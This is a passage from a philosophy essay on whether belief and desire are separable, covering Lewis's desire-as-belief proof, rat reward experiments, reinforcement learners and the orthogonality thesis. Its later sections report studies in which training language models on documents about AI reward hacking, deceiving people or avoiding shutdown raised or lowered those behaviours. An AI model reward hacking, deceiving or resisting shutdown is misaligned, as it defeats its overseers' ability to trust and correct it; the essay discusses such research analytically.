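Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which describes a person's state of mind with two functions. P gives her degree of belief in each proposition, from 0 to 1. V gives each proposition's desirability, which is how much she would like it to be true.

A proposition can usually come true in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, its desirability depends on how desirable each of these ways is, and on how likely each is if the proposition is true. Philosophers call the most detailed ways, which settle everything that matters to the person, possible worlds. Jeffrey's formula is:

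V(A) = the sum of V(w) × P(w | A) over every world w in which A is true

Here P(w | A) is the probability of w given A.

Suppose Maya gives rain at the beach a value of −4 and rain while she is at home with a book a value of 2. She thinks that if it rains on Saturday, there is a 25 per cent chance she'll be at the beach and a 75 per cent chance she'll be at home. So V(rain) = 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, and she mildly hopes for rain. Then she promises a friend that she'll go to the beach whatever the weather. V(rain) falls to −4, and she dreads rain.

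Maya's desire about rain changed because her beliefs changed, but her opinions of a wet beach and a wet day at home stayed the same. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz suggests looking at maximally specific propositions to separate out the effect of a person's beliefs on her desires. A Humean can treat the values of worlds as a person's basic desires, and her other desires as the result of combining these with her beliefs.

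Jeffrey's theory doesn't specify what the basic values should be. An agent that valued worlds only by how many grains of sand it had counted in them would satisfy the theory. This isn't evidence for the orthogonality thesis, though, because the theory takes the values of worlds as given and doesn't address whether beliefs could have produced them.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis's opponent adds a further requirement. For each proposition A, let G be the proposition that A would be good. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, every rational person satisfies this equation:

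V(A) = P(G)

V now runs from 0, for what is certainly bad, to 1, for what is certainly good. If Maya is 60 per cent confident that a new bridge would be good, she should desire it to degree 0.6.

Lewis published a simpler version of his proof in 1996. It has four steps:

1. Learning that A is true doesn't change V(A).
2. The thesis must hold after she learns A as well as before, so P(G) must equal P(G | A). In other words, A and G must be probabilistically independent.
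3. Learning that at least one of A and G is true destroys this independence.
4. So nobody can satisfy the thesis both before and after learning this.

Step 1, known as Invariance, seems to follow from Jeffrey's formula, because V(A) is an average over the worlds in which A is true, and learning A doesn't change how likely those worlds are relative to one another.

To see how step 3 works, let A be the proposition that the council will build the bridge. Maya gives A a probability of 0.5 and G a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. A reliable councillor then tells her that the council will build the bridge, or that it would be good if it did, or both. She rules out the possibility that neither is true and divides the other probabilities by 0.8 so they add up to 1 again.

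| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The council builds it, and it wouldn't be good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The council doesn't build it, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The council doesn't build it, and it wouldn't be good | 0.2 | 0 |

Her confidence that the bridge would be good is now 0.75 (0.375 + 0.375). But her confidence that it would be good given that the council builds it is still 0.6 (0.375 ÷ 0.625), so A and G are no longer independent.

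We can also see the problem more directly. The councillor's news doesn't rule out any world in which the council builds the bridge, so by Jeffrey's formula Maya's desire for the bridge stays at 0.6. But the desire-as-belief thesis implies that it should rise to 0.75.

The same thing happens with any other probabilities, as long as Maya is uncertain about both propositions and they start out independent. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) add that it wouldn't help to require only that desire be nearly equal or proportional to belief, because the two can diverge dramatically.

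### Conditional belief and expected goodness

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that most of Lewis's critics accept the proof and dispute only its importance. Several of them have proposed other ways to connect desires with beliefs about goodness. Campbell himself thinks the proof relies on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

Huw Price suggested replacing P(G) with P(G | A). Maya's desire for the bridge should then match how strongly she believes that it would be good, supposing the council builds it. The change also makes sense because the council's decision can be evidence about the bridge. If the council only builds bridges that engineers have approved, its decision to build one is evidence that the bridge would be good. Price's version still holds after the councillor's news, since P(G | A) and V(A) both stay at 0.6.

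The simplest way to satisfy Price's equation is to give every good world a value of 1 and every other world a value of 0. V(A) is then the probability that the world is good, given A. But a Humean can say that someone with these values has one basic desire, that the world be good, and that her beliefs only tell her how to satisfy it. An anti-Humean would have to add that every rational agent must have this desire. Lewis agreed that this would be a form of anti-Humeanism, but not the right form. The equation also gives no reason to think that every intelligent agent must have this desire.

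Another problem with the simple thesis is that it treats goodness as all or nothing. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, gives the example of two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. Suppose you are 98 per cent sure it would be good to save Ann. You also think saving both would be twice as desirable as saving only her, so you'd be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and tossing a coin to save both or neither. The thesis implies that you should be 196 per cent sure it would be good to save both, which is impossible.

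Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by allowing many degrees of goodness. On his view, a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. If building the bridge would give a 60 per cent chance that the world will be good to degree 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it will be good to degree 5, Maya should desire the bridge to degree 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

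Broome thought that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept his formula. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans disagree, but the formula can't settle their dispute. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's own once we group worlds by how much the person values them.

### Does "good" always mean the same thing?

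Lewis assumed that G is the same proposition before and after Maya learns something. Hájek and Pettit point out that this is false on some theories of value. If "the bridge would be good" means "I approve of the bridge", the proposition it expresses depends on the speaker and her state of mind at the time. When the councillor's news changes Maya's attitudes, it may also change which proposition her words express. G could then change in a way that keeps the equation true.

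Lewis thought this was too easy. If we may choose a new G for each state of mind, we can nearly always find some proposition whose probability happens to match the desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that being easy doesn't make the solution fail, and that established ethical theories give us principled ways to choose G. For example, some consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results by the agent's own expectations. What is right for Maya then changes as her expectations change.

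I think this reply succeeds against Lewis, but the version about approval doesn't help the motivating-belief objection. If "good" only reports the speaker's approval, a sand-counter that approves of counting can truly say counting is good. The consequentialist version is more promising because it can treat goodness itself as the same for everyone. But it still needs an explanation of why every agent who believes an act is right would want to do it.

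Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and separate facts from values. They treat each world as a pair consisting of its ordinary facts and its truths about value. If someone's beliefs about values are independent of her beliefs about facts, learning a fact won't change her beliefs about values. She can then satisfy both the desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance. The councillor's news caused trouble because it combined information about facts and values.

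This shows that the thesis isn't always contradictory, but it protects only a narrow version of it. Whether a bridge would be good depends on ordinary facts, such as how much traffic there is, so it isn't purely a matter of value. Bradley and List themselves think that the most defensible version of the thesis covers only propositions that specify every ordinary fact. They also accept that these three claims are inconsistent:

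- A person's desire for something always equals her belief that it is desirable.
- Her desire for it never changes when she learns that it is true.
- There is sometimes a correlation between something's being true and its being desirable.

Humeans reject the first claim. Bradley and List think that their opponents can reject either of the others, depending on the case.

### Is Invariance true?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. Jeffrey's V measures how welcome it would be to learn that something is true, so the more confident you become of something good, the less you gain by hearing it. If you are almost certain that you'll survive the day, hearing that you will isn't very welcome news. Once you are completely certain, it isn't news, and its value is zero on Jeffrey's usual scale.

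Lewis kept the values of worlds fixed because he held that a complete description of a world includes what is good there, so someone evaluating the world doesn't need to consult her own moral opinions. He imagined that pain was the only good thing and that everyone was about to suffer terribly forever. He said this would be good and valued the case highly, though he gave it a negligible probability. Bradley and Stefánsson object that Lewis's view requires propositions that include claims about their own goodness, which anti-Humeans needn't believe exist.

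They seem to be right about news, but rejecting Invariance creates a new difficulty for the desire-as-belief thesis. When Maya learns that the council has built the bridge, her desire for it becomes neutral. The equation then holds only if the expected goodness of the bridge also falls to neutral. But the arrival of a vaccine doesn't normally make people doubt that it is good.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Maya can keep ranking worlds in the same order. "Good to degree 8" measures how much better something is than what she already expected, so it picks out different worlds after she learns the bridge exists. This makes the equation consistent. But a moral realist who says relieving suffering is good usually doesn't mean that it is better than she expected.

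### What the proof rules out

Lewis's proof rules out a very precise connection between belief and desire, on which the strength of a rational person's desire always equals her confidence in a fixed proposition about goodness while the values of worlds stay the same. Lewis thought this covered besires too. But in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest that anti-Humeans could say that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express their view. They also suggest using causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the case of Ann and Bob is just as much of a problem for a simple causal version of the thesis.

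Anti-Humeans such as Nagel, McDowell and Dancy don't need an exact equation between strength of belief and strength of motivation. Someone might be certain that she ought to return a library book but feel only slightly motivated to do it, and be less certain that she ought to leave her job but feel strongly motivated to resign. Each belief could still motivate her by itself. The motivating-belief objection doesn't depend on an equation either. It requires only that certain beliefs about what is good motivate every intelligent agent and outweigh its other motivations.

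The desire-as-belief thesis isn't clearly anti-Humean. Bradley and Stefánsson treat it as a claim about what rationality requires, and Smith allows that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A Humean might also accept that a rational person desires something to the extent that she believes it would satisfy her considered desires. This is the desire-as-belief thesis with "good" understood in a Humean way, and Lewis's proof applies to it too. So the proof can't show that Humeans are right about motivation, because it counts against a simple equation that people on either side might accept.

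### Two descriptions of the same preferences

Lewis assumed that each person has a particular P and a particular V. But if we know only someone's preferences, Jeffrey's theory often allows more than one pair of P and V. The theory is called the Jeffrey-Bolker theory in this context because Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that derives P and V from preferences.

Suppose Tom has a stall at tomorrow's fair, and the only question that matters to him is whether it will be sunny or wet. Hearing no news has a value of 0. Here are two descriptions of him:

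| | First P | First V | Second P | Second V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the first description, Tom thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and he wants sun as much as he dreads rain. In the second, he expects sun but dreads rain much more than he wants sun. In both, he prefers hearing that it will be sunny to hearing nothing, and hearing nothing to hearing that it will rain.

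The two descriptions agree because P × V is the same in each, 0.5 for sun and −0.5 for rain. We get the second P by adding half of this product to the first P, which gives 0.75 for sun and 0.25 for rain. Dividing the product by the second P gives the second V.

With only two worlds, it is no surprise that several descriptions fit. But the same method works with any number of worlds, as long as V always stays above −2. For every proposition A, the new functions are:

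P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + V(A)/2)

V′(A) = V(A) ÷ (1 + V(A)/2)

V′ rises whenever V rises, so the new pair ranks all propositions in the same order. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average value of all the worlds is 0. Watching Tom's preferences change as he learns doesn't help us choose between the pairs either, because if we update both in the usual way, they still give the same ranking.

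The two descriptions give Tom different beliefs, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit only changes the units. In the first description, Tom thinks sun and rain are equally likely, while in the second he thinks sun is three times as likely as rain. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that when preferences don't settle the probability function P in Jeffrey's theory, the possible functions must order propositions differently by likelihood.

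In *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018), Abram Demski explains the result geometrically. He represents each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is P and whose vertical length is P × V. The arrow's slope is therefore V, and we can rotate the axes without changing the order of the slopes. In his example, a traveller can take the left or right path, and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. The left path leads to a golden city in one world and a swamp in the other. After Demski rotates the axes by 30 degrees, the traveller seems to treat going left as evidence that she is in the world where it leads to the swamp. She still goes left, because the new values make up for the new probabilities.

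### When are P and V unique?

We could have added a different multiple, c, of P × V to Tom's probabilities. Since probabilities can't be negative, 1 + cV(A) can't be either. If there is no limit to how good things can be for Tom, c can't be negative. If there is no limit to how bad they can be, c can't be positive. So if V is unlimited in both directions, c must be 0, and only one P fits his preferences. V is then unique too, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. It isn't obvious that anyone's desires are unlimited in both directions.

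We can also settle P with more information. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts with a ranking of propositions by how likely someone finds them and a ranking of her preferences. With suitable assumptions about both rankings, P is unique, and so is V apart from its unit and zero point. Joyce thinks it was a mistake to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, proves a similar result about P for finite rankings. In Tom's case, knowing whether he finds sun more likely than rain would decide between the two descriptions in the table, but other values of c would also make sun more likely. To fix P exactly, we'd need a finer comparison, such as whether he finds sun just as likely as at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin.

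L. J. Savage's older decision theory derives a unique probability function P from preferences alone, but it assumes that an outcome is equally desirable whatever state the world is in. Lemonade is better on hot days, so the outcome has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the theory then requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. If we drop the assumption, P is no longer unique, because a prize worth 10 in a state with probability 0.5 contributes as much to an act's expected value as a prize worth 20 in a state with probability 0.25.

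### Are belief and desire still distinct?

Demski thinks the geometric picture suggests that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". One reader replied that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had introduced probabilities through rules for coherent belief, without starting from preferences. If Jaynes's approach works, we can understand what probabilities are without asking what anyone wants.

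In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott distinguishes two views of what P represents. Constructivists think that preferences are fundamental and that P only describes patterns in them. Realists think that P represents a person's actual degrees of belief, which help to cause her preferences. For a constructivist, there may be no fact about which description of Tom is correct. If so, it is hard to say what Humeans mean when they call his beliefs and desires distinct existences.

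Even on this view, Tom still prefers sun to rain. Both descriptions rank the worlds in the same order, as they do for any agent we redescribe this way. A sand-counter would still prefer worlds in which it finished the count and would make the same choices. So the result doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis if we identify final goals with how an agent ranks worlds.

A realist can say that the result only limits what we can learn from preferences. We can't work out a rectangle's length and width from its area alone, but they are still different things. Tom either expects sun or he doesn't, and we might find out by asking him or by seeing whether rain surprises him. This seems to me the better view of people, because belief affects much more than what they prefer. But it means Humeans can't cite the success of decision theory as evidence that belief and desire are separate states. They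 need evidence about what goes on inside people when they believe and want things.

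## Are beliefs and desires separate in brains and in machines?

If beliefs and desires are separate states, an experimenter should be able to change an agent's information without changing its motivation, or the reverse. This is hard to test on people, because news often changes what they want, and nobody can give them a new basic desire on demand. Rats are easier to experiment on, and engineers can build machines and look inside them.

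Passing this test, like modal separability, does not establish the Humean theory of motivation, because some of the agent's beliefs might still produce desires on their own.

### Rats that went off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food whether or not they pressed the lever. Adams and Dickinson then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. They gave the other rats an aversion to the second food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

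The rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less. No food arrived during the test, so they can't have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They seem to have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The other group had also been ill, and its aversion was about as strong when checked later, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

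In this experiment, motivation changed while information about the lever stayed the same. Training a rat changes its information instead. A hungry rat that learns which lever delivers food doesn't become hungrier as a result.

Rats don't always act this way. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become averse to sugar pellets still pressed for them out of habit. They pressed as much as other rats did while no pellets arrived, and pressed less than the others only once the pellets came back.

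Hunger can also fail to have the expected effect. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were tested when less hungry. They pressed just as much as hungry rats, unless they had already eaten that food when less hungry. Apparently they had to find out that the food was less enjoyable when they were less hungry. An anti-Humean might see this as information changing a desire, but a Humean can say that the rats' experience of how much they liked the food, rather than a belief, changed what they wanted.

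### A sudden taste for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats could come to want something that had repelled them without tasting it again. They delivered liquids through a tube into the mouths of 12 rats. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever came before nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

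After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were badly short of sodium, a state none of the rats had ever been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed, gripped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When the rats' sodium levels recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted anything so salty since the day of the test.

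*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives a formula for this, which Robinson and Berridge apply to their rats. The formula adds log κ to the value the brain has learned for a cue, where κ is a number that depends on the state of the body. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and a shortage of sodium raises log κ to 5, the lever's value becomes 3 and the rat approaches it, even though the learned value is still −2.

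This is good evidence that a rat's information about the lever isn't a besire. If a single state had contained both the information and the motivation, the rats couldn't have gone from avoiding the lever to seeking it while still connecting it with salt. The study used only twelve rats, but nearly all of them showed the change.

Salt may be a special case, however. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, no other food is known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal depending on its bodily state. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats short of sodium failed to perform actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again. They suggest that the cue explains the different results, because a lever that has always appeared just before salt can itself become attractive.

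Experiments like these have led some neuroscientists to divide what we ordinarily call desire into parts. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, distinguish "liking", "wanting" and learning as separable parts of reward. Robinson and Berridge think that an addict could want a drug even when she knows that taking it will be unpleasant. This is hard to fit with Sinhababu's account, on which a desire both motivates us and makes the prospect of getting what we desire pleasant. It gives anti-Humeans little support, though, because craving something one expects to hate isn't the same as believing that it is good.

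### The brain's reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder, who wrote about Ronnie and Bradley) argued in 2004 that neuroscience supports the Humean side. Joshua May sets out the case in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012). The brain's reward system seems essential for normal motivation. It is also involved in pleasure and in the kind of learning that goes with basic motivation, so our ultimate desires seem to be located there. Some actions bypass it, such as habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome, but these are poor models for acting on a moral belief.

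The salt research fits this picture. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in a central part of the rat's reward system became less active than usual when a rat with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger bursts of activity than sugar had, so the activity depended on the rat's needs as well as on the taste.

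May's objection resembles the one Pettit made to Smith. All this would show only that a desire comes before every normal action, not that it comes before the belief that one ought to act. If Roberta's belief about the textile workers set off activity in her reward system, a brain scan might show the desire at work without revealing whether she had it before she went to the film. A dormant desire needn't produce any activity at all. (The patients with ventromedial damage don't settle this either, since at most they show that a moral judgement can fail to motivate.)

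Besides its argument from the altruism of other primates, *Humean Moral Motivation* appeals to Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a psychological mechanism unless nothing else could produce its behaviour. It argues that beliefs and desires could produce moral action, so we shouldn't add a special process by which beliefs create desires. But the rule can't show that there is no such process, and relying on it too heavily can lead to mistakes. Someone who had seen only the first lever experiment with rats could have explained all lever-pressing by beliefs and desires, and would have been wrong about the habits.

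### Planners and stored values

People can design machines that have belief and desire in separate parts. A planner, for example, has a world model, which predicts where each action leads, and a reward function, which scores the results. If a robot with this design is at a junction, its world model might predict that the left corridor leads to apples and the right corridor leads to nuts. If its reward function gives apples 10 and nuts 6, the robot goes left because it expects a higher reward there.

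A different kind of robot has no model of the corridors. It stores only a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each situation s, and picks the action with the highest value. It learns these values by trying things out and applying a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and s′ is the situation it has reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The part in square brackets is how much better or worse things went than the robot had predicted. The learning rate, α, determines how much of this difference the robot adds to the old value.

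After enough practice, this learner has Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 6, so it goes left too, and its behavior looks the same as the other robot's.

Suppose their owner reduces the reward for apples to zero and sends both robots a message saying so. The planner changes one entry in its reward function, compares 0 with 6, and turns right on its next trip. The learner can't use the message, because its rule responds only to rewards it has received. It goes left and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, and no further rewards after the trip, Q(left) falls to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. Four more unrewarded trips take it to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, which is below 6, so the learner turns right on the next trip. In a longer maze this would take longer, because the change has to pass back to the junction through the values of all the later steps.

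The planner resembles Adams and Dickinson's rats, which pressed the lever less as soon as they disliked the food, while the learner resembles the rats with a habit, which kept pressing until they had tasted the food again.

The owner could instead have left the reward for apples at 10 and taken the apples away. The planner would then change its model rather than its reward function, much as a person might learn that there are no apples left rather than stop liking them. In the learner, removing the apples causes the same fall in Q(left) as changing their reward, so someone who inspected it afterwards couldn't tell whether it had lost a desire or gained a belief.

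### Is a stored value a besire?

Q(left) = 10 is arguably a besire. Like a belief, it predicts how much reward will follow, and the robot corrects it when the prediction is wrong. But it also works as a desire, because the robot goes left whenever this number is the highest. The same number is both the prediction and the motivation, so nobody could change one without changing the other.

A Humean might object that the number doesn't move the robot by itself. The robot also follows a rule, "pick the action with the highest value", and with the opposite rule it would turn right while storing the same numbers. So perhaps, the Humean could say, the number is a belief about reward and the rule is a desire for reward. But the planner needs such a rule too. If it picked the action with the lowest score, it would avoid apples, and we would no longer say that its reward function represented what it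 wanted. If the rule doesn't count as an extra desire in the planner, it is hard to see why it should in the learner.

So besires, or something very close to them, are possible, and people have built machines that have them. This is a problem for any Humean who claims that belief and desire must be separate in every possible agent, but not for the orthogonality thesis. The learner's besires restrict how it can change its mind, but not which goals it could have had. If the owner had rewarded nuts with 10 and apples with 6 from the start, the same learner in the same corridors would have learned to go right.

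The planner is more directly useful to a defender of orthogonality. The Jeffrey-Bolker result implied that an agent's preferences may not reveal a unique division between belief and desire, but the planner's designers don't have to infer the division from its preferences, because they can see which part contains the model and which contains the rewards. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes prediction and planning, so highly intelligent agents would probably need something like the planner's model, even if they also stored values for familiar actions.

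### Almost any reward

A task with two corridors requires far less than general intelligence. But Dung's argument from reinforcement learning extends to much more capable systems, since even a large model with sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something as simple as the score in a video game.

A trained system's designers could have rewarded it for something else, whether it stores a world model or only action values. This argument therefore doesn't require belief and desire to be separate inside the system. Orthogonality could be true even if every agent had only besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires.

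Dung mentions some limits. Rewards can't be too sparse, because a robot that never happens to reach an apple will never learn to get one. Some systems learn by imitating examples rather than earning rewards, and it is harder to say what final goals they would have, if any. Dung also uses "goal" in an undemanding sense, in which stating a system's goal is a way of describing a pattern in its behaviour.

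Even a system that learns from rewards may not adopt a goal that matches the reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for finding apples, and every apple it has found was in a red box. It may have learned to look for apples or to look for red boxes, and nobody can tell which until it encounters an apple outside a red box or a red box with no apple. This makes it harder for designers to choose a system's goals, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence would favour good ones.

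### Do intelligent agents need values to know what matters?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that examples like the planner are misleading because no real agent could examine every option. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. The real world offers far more possibilities. To act, an agent has to ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant. Heylighen argues that living things use values to do this. A bitter taste, for example, is both an unpleasant experience and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that an AI built to maximise one simple quantity would have too many options to deal with.

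He is right that an intelligent agent needs some way of deciding what deserves its attention, but what deserves attention depends on the agent's goal. A chess program with the goal of losing would also need to pick out promising moves, though different ones. A sand-counter would have to notice tides and ignore sunsets. This need for selective attention rules out an agent with only a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent's way of selecting must include concern for human beings.

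Heylighen argues separately that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict the next word in enormous quantities of human writing, and he thinks they absorb the writers' values. He says that a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong", and that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

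This seems to confuse what a system learned from one body of text with what it could have learned from another. If language models get their values from their training text, training them on different text should give them different values. Researchers have tested something close to this prediction.

### Language models and what they read about AI

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether training an AI on claims about its behaviour could change that behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task-setter didn't intend, such as writing a glowing phone review that hides the phone's faults. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, generated a large collection of documents describing a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude always hacks when it can, and a second collection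 describing a world in which Claude never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of a model doing it.

The researchers then trained several models on one collection or the other. Their largest model had been reward hacking on 4.7 per cent of the test tasks. That rate rose to 9.1 per cent after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on documents about a Claude that doesn't. The rate for a smaller model, Haiku, rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after training on the former and fell to 2.9 per cent after training on the latter. However, one model in the series didn't hack more after training on the documents about a Claude that hacks. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers added the kind of training that companies use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant.

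In a more ambitious experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only what it read about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. For many of these scenarios, they had written extra training documents about AI systems in similar situations. They held back the other scenarios to see whether the effects would spread to them. The percentages show how often each version chose the misaligned option.

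| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text. Stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect that spread to the held-back scenarios, while stories about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't. The first row is also a problem for Heylighen, because a model trained on ordinary human writing chose the misaligned option almost half the time, so absorbing what people write doesn't reliably produce good choices.

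### Did the models' beliefs change their motivation?

An anti-Humean might welcome these results. The models seem to have learned some facts, and their behaviour changed as a result, without anyone rewarding the new behaviour.

But a Humean has a natural explanation. A language model already tends to write whatever fits the character it is playing, so if it is playing Claude and learns that Claude hacks, it will hack more often. Similarly, an actor who learns that her character is a thief will start stealing on stage without needing a new desire to steal. On this account, the model got a belief about the character from the documents, and its existing disposition to play the part led it to hack more. Some of the documents in Hu's experiment also claimed that hacking is the most efficient way to get reward, which is a belief about means.

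The training probably also changed more than beliefs. Telling a friend that the shop is shut gives him a piece of information and leaves the rest of his mind as it was. But training a language model adjusts the same numbers that determine everything it does, so researchers can't assume that they have added a fact and left its dispositions alone. In Hu's experiment, even the documents about a Claude that never hacks made the largest model reason about reward more often, from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent of the time. The documents in Tice's experiment told stories in which an AI faces a choice and picks one of the options, and a model could learn to imitate those choices without forming any view about what AI systems are like.

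Imitation seems to matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a method for reducing misaligned behaviour and found that documents with examples of the behaviour worked consistently better than documents that only described it. The collection with examples was also nearly twice as large, which may explain part of the difference. A document can also promote a value without using the word "ought". The 2,500 documents written for *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) contained no instruction to care about animals, but they always portrayed concern for animal welfare as leading to better results.

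Training probably changed both what the models represented and what they were disposed to do, and these experiments can't separate the two changes. A better test would be to find a model's representation of a fact, change only that, and check whether the model's choices change in situations where its existing dispositions give it no reason to choose differently.

Even if the anti-Humean is right about these models, that isn't enough to support the motivating-belief objection. Hu's models changed in opposite directions depending on which fiction they had read, and the fictions were about what Claude does rather than what is good. It is also unclear how long such changes last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the effects lasted through later training in some studies, but in another they tended to disappear once the models had been trained to reason.

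Tice's models offer some support for orthogonality. One version was first trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text plus text about well-behaved AI. After further training as assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first version still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the second. Their average scores on seven tests of ability were fairly close, at 49 and 45 per cent. Two systems of similar ability can therefore differ a great deal in what they choose, at least when the systems are small and the choices are answers to multiple-choice questions.

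## Can a final goal be irrational?

Even if an agent that plans brilliantly and wants only to count sand is possible, there could still be something wrong with it. Instrumentalists think that practical reason can criticise only an agent's choice of means, so they deny that the fault could lie in its final goal. They would say that the agent makes a mistake if it tries to catch grains in a sieve with holes too large to hold them, but that wanting to count them is not a mistake.

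The Humean theory of motivation, which is about what causes people to act, is easily confused with instrumentalism, which is about what we can criticise them for. A Humean can agree with Parfit that it is irrational not to mind agony on future Tuesdays, and so reject instrumentalism. It is also consistent to accept instrumentalism and reject the Humean theory. Suppose a man becomes convinced that old coins are worth having for their own sake, and this belief alone makes him want to collect them. That would refute the Humean theory, but an instrumentalist could still say that he would have been no less rational if the belief had not made him want them.

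### Williams on internal and external reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we can call someone irrational for not wanting to do something only if they could come to want it by deliberating from motivations they already have.

Williams distinguished two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the act would serve one of the person's motives, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever those motives are. The simplest internal theory is that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams called it "sub-Humean" because he thought Hume's own views were more complex.

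One problem for the simple theory is false belief. A man wants a gin and tonic and thinks that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he does just as they would if the bottle held gin. But Williams said that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he has. His desire to drink what is in the bottle rests on a mistake, and drinking it won't satisfy his desire for gin. He is still acting rationally, given what he believes. Parfit (2001) made the same distinction with a guest who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for the guest to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to.

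Hume could accept all of this, but Williams also had a broad view of deliberation. In a later paper he wrote that someone has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from his existing motivations. Finding a means to an end is only one kind of route. A woman who wants both a swim and a large lunch may realise that she can have both if she swims first. If she can't satisfy both desires, she can consider which matters more to her. Imagination can also change what people want. A man who longs to live on a remote island may lose the desire when he pictures the winters there. Williams didn't think there was a sharp boundary between reasoning and inspiration.

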